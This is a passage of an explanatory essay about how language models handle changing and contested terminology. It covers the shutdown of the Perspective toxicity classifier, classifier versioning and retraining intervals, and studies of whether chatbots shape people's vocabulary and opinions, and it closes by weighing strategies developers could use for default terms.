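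Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to check old scores or score new texts.

Perspective's judgements will continue to affect models after the service ends, however. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often, so filtering with it removed a disproportionate amount of such text from training data. Grading the resulting models with the same service could not reveal what the filter had removed. A model trained on that data may interpret reclaimed words poorly for as long as it is in use.

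### Following a norm and measuring against one

No single classifier could meet the needs of all Jigsaw's users. Moderators need one that changes with their community's norms, but researchers asking whether online discussion has become ruder since 2020 need one that stays the same. Perspective changed too often to measure such trends, and it gave moderators no way to tell what had changed.

With two fixed versions, an operator could separate the effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they flag these shares of comments:

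| | Comments from 2020 | Comments from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 version | 10% | 9% |
| 2026 version | 7% | 6% |

Someone who kept only the original scores from each year would see a fall from 10% to 6% and conclude that people had become much more polite. Either version alone shows a fall of one percentage point, and the other three points come from the change of version. The two rows also measure different things, since the older version estimates what people would have objected to in 2020 and the newer one estimates what they object to now.

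Pozzobon and colleagues therefore ask providers to number their versions and announce changes, and ask researchers to publish the date of every score. They also recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, everything in the benchmark needs rescoring.

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to be able to cite a version and run it again years later, which a version number alone doesn't guarantee. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive records how a late version of the service scored those texts, but researchers can't use it to run the 2020 version or to score a comment written in 2027.

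The likely successors have the same weakness. OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and the model it refers to may change. Models that read a written policy can have fixed weights, but their decisions also depend on the policy. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people keep track of prompt versions no better than Jigsaw kept track of its models. A report of a dated score from such a system should therefore identify the model and include the exact policy text.

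Keeping old versions available costs money, and some users will keep using them long after their faults are known. Keeping them still seems worthwhile for research. For moderation, an operator could retire the old version on an announced date, after giving publishers time to compare the two versions on their own comments. Otherwise, a publisher that removed every comment scoring above 0.5 would find its moderation suddenly much more lenient without knowing why.

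### Who supplies the new labels?

Relabelling posts for one word takes fairly little time. If five people each spend half a minute on each of 1,000 posts, the work takes about 42 hours in total. Relabelling a whole collection of 25,000 posts would take over 1,000 hours, and the labellers would spend much of that time reading abuse, which can harm them.

Choosing those people is harder, especially while a norm is disputed. If 55% of a community objects to a use, a majority of a random five-person panel will accept it about 41% of the time. A developer who keeps only the majority vote records a nearly even split as a firm label, and the next panel may reverse it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend a score that reflects how much annotators agree, and want developers to publish who the annotators were and what instructions they received. Perspective's users never had that information, so they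 could measure its bias against some groups but not trace the cause.

Waiting for the dispute to settle would give cleaner labels, but the model would keep applying the old norm until then. A developer could instead record the disagreement and let each operator decide how much agreement to require before removing a post.

When pretraining on recent text, the developer has to consider who wrote it, because text from older models can pass on some of their outdated usage. Suppose people now use a new term 90% of the time, but a quarter of recent pages come from older models that use it only 38% of the time. The new term's share across all recent pages is then 77%. Human authors' usage is the better target, if the developer can tell human text from model text.

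### How often is often enough?

The answer depends on how far behind a developer is willing to fall. Rearranging the earlier formula for an S-curve around its midpoint gives the time in which usage moves by a share D:

L = (2/k) × ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)) years.

If the limit is ten percentage points and k = 0.5, then L, the greatest age the training data should reach, is about ten months. If the developer needs three months to turn finished data into a released model, it has to release a new one about every seven months. For a change as fast as the one from "Negro" to "Black" in survey questions, the data could be at most four and a half months old, which leaves six weeks between releases. A change as slow as the one in American spelling would allow more than ten years.

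These intervals are optimistic because they assume each new model matches usage on the last day of its data, but a model trained on a mixture of old and new text does not.

Frequent retraining is a poor remedy when a name changes by decree. If a developer releases a model every six months and needs three months to prepare each one, the first model whose data include the change would come out six months after the decree on average, and nine at worst. Even then, the new name would be rare in the data. If the training text covers ten years evenly and the decree came two months before the end, at most 1.7% of the mentions can postdate it. New comparisons that favour the new name would work better than waiting for it to spread across the web, and a line in the system prompt would work the same day.

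*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining a classifier when monitors detect a change in the posts or in the classifier's behaviour, rather than on a fixed schedule. The retraining updates a small part of the classifier on the posts it is most likely to get wrong, including harmless ones it might flag. This raised the share of toxic posts the classifier caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a collection written to be difficult.

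If people keep using a word as before but others begin to object to it, most of Xin and colleagues' monitors would miss the change, because the posts and the classifier's scores stay the same. Only the monitors that rely on human labels could detect it, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not be immediately available in a live service. An operator who wants to catch such a change still needs a panel to relabel posts every year, even when nothing seems to have changed.

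## Do models themselves slow or steer the change?

Hundreds of millions of people now read what chatbots write, so a model's choice of words may affect theirs. If a popular model keeps using an old term, its readers may too, which could stall a reform that would otherwise have succeeded.

### The lock-in argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models preserves older, less inclusive language about people after a social movement has challenged it. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, added that this could make it harder to change a norm, as with singular "they", or to reclaim a slur, as with "queer".

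The argument is that models keep old words common and so make reformers' job harder. A model learns the words of the period its training text comes from, and people who read its output copy those words. Their writing and the model's own text then enter the training data of later models.

Most evidence for the step about learning is indirect, but *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) tested models' word choice directly, using gender-neutral nouns and singular "they". The models generally didn't associate the neutral forms with qualities such as naturalness or grammaticality, so someone who asked for natural English might get the older form. They could also endorse a neutral word when discussing language but not use it in other writing. The models are at least two years old, and many people still use the older forms, so the result isn't clear evidence of a lag.

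Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could retrain models often enough to keep up with social movements. That worry is now dated, since some models come out within months of the end of their training data. Their main example also shows that a movement can change the text models learn from. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and updated articles about earlier ones. Bender and colleagues caution that movements with little media coverage don't change the text in this way. Filters can also remove text that reflects a movement's influence. The makers of one large training collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, which removed writing by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography.

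### Do people pick up a model's words?

Writers can spread a model's words without starting to use those words themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave a model their views on political questions, then edited the paragraphs it wrote until the text reflected their opinions. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were small. Writers could therefore easily publish an outdated term from a model's draft under their own names, although they might look harder at a word that could offend.

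Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have absorbed a word, because nobody can paste text into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of spontaneous podcast conversation in English in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised July 2026). To identify words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had GPT models polish scientific abstracts and compared the words before and after. In one set of abstracts, polishing by GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380.

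"Delve" might have become more common anyway, so the researchers used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For each word, they took 100 "donor" words whose frequency had followed a similar path in the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found the weighted average of the donors that best matched the word's path, and used that average after the release as their estimate. They excluded as donors any words that ChatGPT overuses or avoids, and the 20 words closest in meaning to the studied word, because people who take up "delve" may drop "explore". In an invented example, if two equally weighted donors appear in 2% and 3% of episodes in a month after the release, the expected figure for "delve" is 2.5%, and an actual figure of 3.6% would be 44% above it.

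In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after the release. The researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 donors in place of "delve", and none departed as far from its expected path, relative to how closely it had followed that path before the release. The rise in "delve" was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample of all topics, while in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found almost no change.

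The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected the donor words too. Even so, the timing of the change and its concentration in words ChatGPT uses especially often are good evidence that ChatGPT influenced speech, at least among podcasters.

The later history of "delve" fits poorly with the lock-in argument. Its use began to decline in mid-2024, and in the six months to April 2026, when the data end, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample of all topics. By then people recognised it as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models had stopped overusing it. The researchers also found that words ChatGPT avoided did not become rarer. A model could hold back a reform by keeping the old term common or by making the new one rare, but the podcasts provide evidence only for the first.

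Yakura and colleagues then ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the chatbot used only one, which the researchers had assigned at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 participants reported noticing the chatbot's vocabulary.

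*Mind the Style* (2026) found no broad shift in users' vocabulary or style towards a chatbot's. It found only weaker links between the users' and the chatbot's use of particular kinds of words, such as emotional ones.

### From "delve" to contested terms

Few people care whether a podcaster says "delve" or a mug is called a cup, but people know that others may judge them for their choice of a contested term. They might resist a model's term if they already dislike it, as most Hispanic adults who know "Latinx" dislike that word. Or they might follow the model more readily than usual for fear of giving offence.

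It seems that nobody has tested whether a model's choice of a contested term affects which terms people then use themselves. The closest experiments used ordinary texts. In *Just Reading?*, Köser, Kuhn and Sczesny (2015) had German speakers read texts that either referred to women and men with matching forms or used masculine forms for everyone. In both of their studies, women used more gender-fair forms after reading the gender-fair text, but men did so only once the researchers had made them aware of the forms. A model that repeats a term without drawing attention to it might likewise influence some groups and not others.

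People can also ask a model which words to avoid. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of trained disabled annotators. Disabled participants agreed about equally with both sets of advice but preferred the model's, mainly because it was consistent and accessibly written. They still valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in the human advice. If other users trust a model's advice as much as these participants did, a model could spread a term faster by recommending it than by repeating it.

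Experiments on opinions are more common. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about social media, some with an assistant that favoured one side, and the assistant influenced their views. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found a similar effect for summaries above search results.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such influence lasts. Its 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53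 and 0.73.

The difference over rules had shrunk by about two-fifths, though the paper calls this slight decay. The remaining difference may partly reflect memory, because participants judged the same dilemmas each time. Still, it is substantial after two weeks. In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules. This stronger leaning was associated with less support for new policies, such as compulsory vaccination, that the chatbot had not been trying to promote or oppose.

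In the first experiment, each person read arguments from these chatbots over about 49 exchanges, whereas a model-written leaflet that uses "autistic person" contains no argument for the term. Yakura and colleagues tested words, but only after a three-minute break. It is therefore unknown how long people keep using a contested term they have picked up from a model.

### When would a delay become permanent?

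Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a mathematical model in which an AI system and its users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The system learns from the users, and each user treats its answer as independent evidence, although the answer partly reflects what that user believed already. Users therefore count their own beliefs twice and become overconfident. If the system gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, each user gives the system's a weight of λ2, and N counts the users plus the system, the group settles on a wrong answer for good when

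(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition doesn't necessarily hold for a service with millions of users, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small GPT model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's views, and on all four topics they converged on an extreme position. This shows that the loop can occur between copies of a language model, but these may be much more suggestible than people.

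The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, variety fell significantly on only two of six measures. They call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns the ideas people raised rather than the terms they used.

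Acceptable usage also differs from the quantity in this mathematical model because it has no fixed true value. Lock-in would mean that models keep writing a term after most people have abandoned it. A simple calculation extends the earlier example, in which older models wrote a quarter of recent pages and so lowered a new term's share of those pages from 90% to 77%. If developers train each new model only on the latest pages and it matches them, the next three models will use the term 77%, 87% and 89% of the time. The gap between people and models shrinks by three-quarters with each generation, so model text delays the change but doesn't stop it. Even if people copied the current model in a quarter of their own choices, the gap would shrink by more than half each time.

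Weidinger and colleagues note that a system that always picks the most likely next word can entrench whatever is most common. This could lengthen the delay. Suppose models again produce a quarter of new pages, and never write the new term because the old one is still more likely. The new term then becomes the majority in new pages only when people use it more than two-thirds of the time, because three-quarters of two-thirds is half. On an S-curve with k = 0.5, people take about 17 months to get from one-half to two-thirds, so the models would switch that much later.

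If models wrote half of all new pages and always used the old term, the new term could never become the majority, even if every human writer used it. The old term would then be locked in, but only if developers did nothing. They could train on human text where they can identify it, collect new comparisons, or add one line to a system prompt.

### Could models rush a change?

Models could also bring about a change too early. Suppose 30% of people use a new term, models use it at the same rate, and a few large developers then switch their models to it completely in the same month. If models write a quarter of new pages, the term's share of new text jumps from 30% to 47.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. An editor who follows common usage might then adopt the term, and so might the next developer who measures its usage.

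Yakura and colleagues compare language models to early broadcasting, because a few systems reach very many people. In their simulation, a committed speaker at the centre of a network spread a word much further than an equally committed speaker placed at random, and reached people who had no direct contact with the centre. The Royal Spanish Academy had a similar position in Spanish spelling, but its reforms were public, whereas a developer may change the instructions for raters without telling anyone.

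Switching too early could also hurt the reform. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" partly because it made them sound like a chatbot. People could avoid a new term for a group for the same reason if most of them first saw it in a chatbot's answers.

### Lead, follow or mirror?

A widely used model may influence usage whichever word it writes, so its developer can't avoid that influence by leaving the model unchanged. The developer could have the model switch to a new term only after it becomes established, adopt a group's stated preference early, or use each user's own term and explain the dispute when asked.

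Waiting for a new term to catch on leaves the decision to the community. Most readers will know the word by the time the model uses it, and the developer doesn't have to guess which campaigns will succeed. But during the delay the model keeps repeating the old term, and most of the harm falls on the people that term describes.

Adopting a new term early gives priority to the people it describes. The name usually matters far more to them than to anyone else, and other readers lose little when a leaflet says "intellectual disability". Early adoption also helps to offset the older text in the training data. But it is hard to find out what the group wants, because campaigners may speak for it years before a survey shows whether its members agree. Survey results also may not apply to other languages. For example, the American survey of autistic adults that *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches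 toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites doesn't show which terms autistic Dutch speakers prefer.

Mirroring respects each user's choice, and a model that used each term as often as its users do would do little to slow or steer the change. But many requests contain no term to mirror, so the developer still needs a default. A model may also adopt the user's politics along with their vocabulary. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that comments written with a model's help shifted towards the stance of whatever they were replying to, though they were also more civil. A useful check, described in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), is to ask the same question in each side's terminology and see whether the model's position changes.

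Three earlier cases show where these approaches differ. For the first approach, suppose the developer waits until a new term accounts for 75% of usage, then waits another year.

| Approach | "Negro" to "Black", which succeeded | "Latinx" for the whole group, which few adopted | Rejection of the r-word, partly reversed on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow after a delay | Switches in about 1973 | Never switches | Keeps avoiding the word, unless it counts posts on X alone |
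| Adopt the group's preference early | Switches in about 1967 if it follows activists, or by 1974 if it follows polls | Switches if it follows advocates, but not if it follows surveys | Keeps avoiding the word |
| Mirror the user | Uses each person's own term | Uses the word with people who use it | Repeats the insult, unless the developer makes an exception |

The 1973 date comes from the curve fitted to survey questions. A developer who relied on polls of Black Americans might have switched no sooner. A developer who followed activists would have switched much sooner, but the same policy would have led them to call all Hispanic people "Latinx". The choice of whose statements count as the group's preference therefore matters at least as much as the choice of whether to move early.

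The r-word is the hardest case for mirroring a user's language, since a model should not repeat an insult back to the user. Counting words is also not enough to measure established usage, because a program that did only that could mistake the surge in the r-word on X for a new norm.

A mixture of approaches handles all three cases better than any single one. The model can use the terms people choose for themselves, except for slurs, and otherwise use the term that a recent survey of the group supports. If there is no such survey, it can follow established usage.

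Developers can also make their own influence easier to see by announcing each change to a default and the evidence for it. For a term that is still spreading, they could copy the WHO's plan for mpox and have the model give both names for a year. Readers would learn the new name while still seeing the old one, and developers would have time to find out whether people were adopting the new name on their own.
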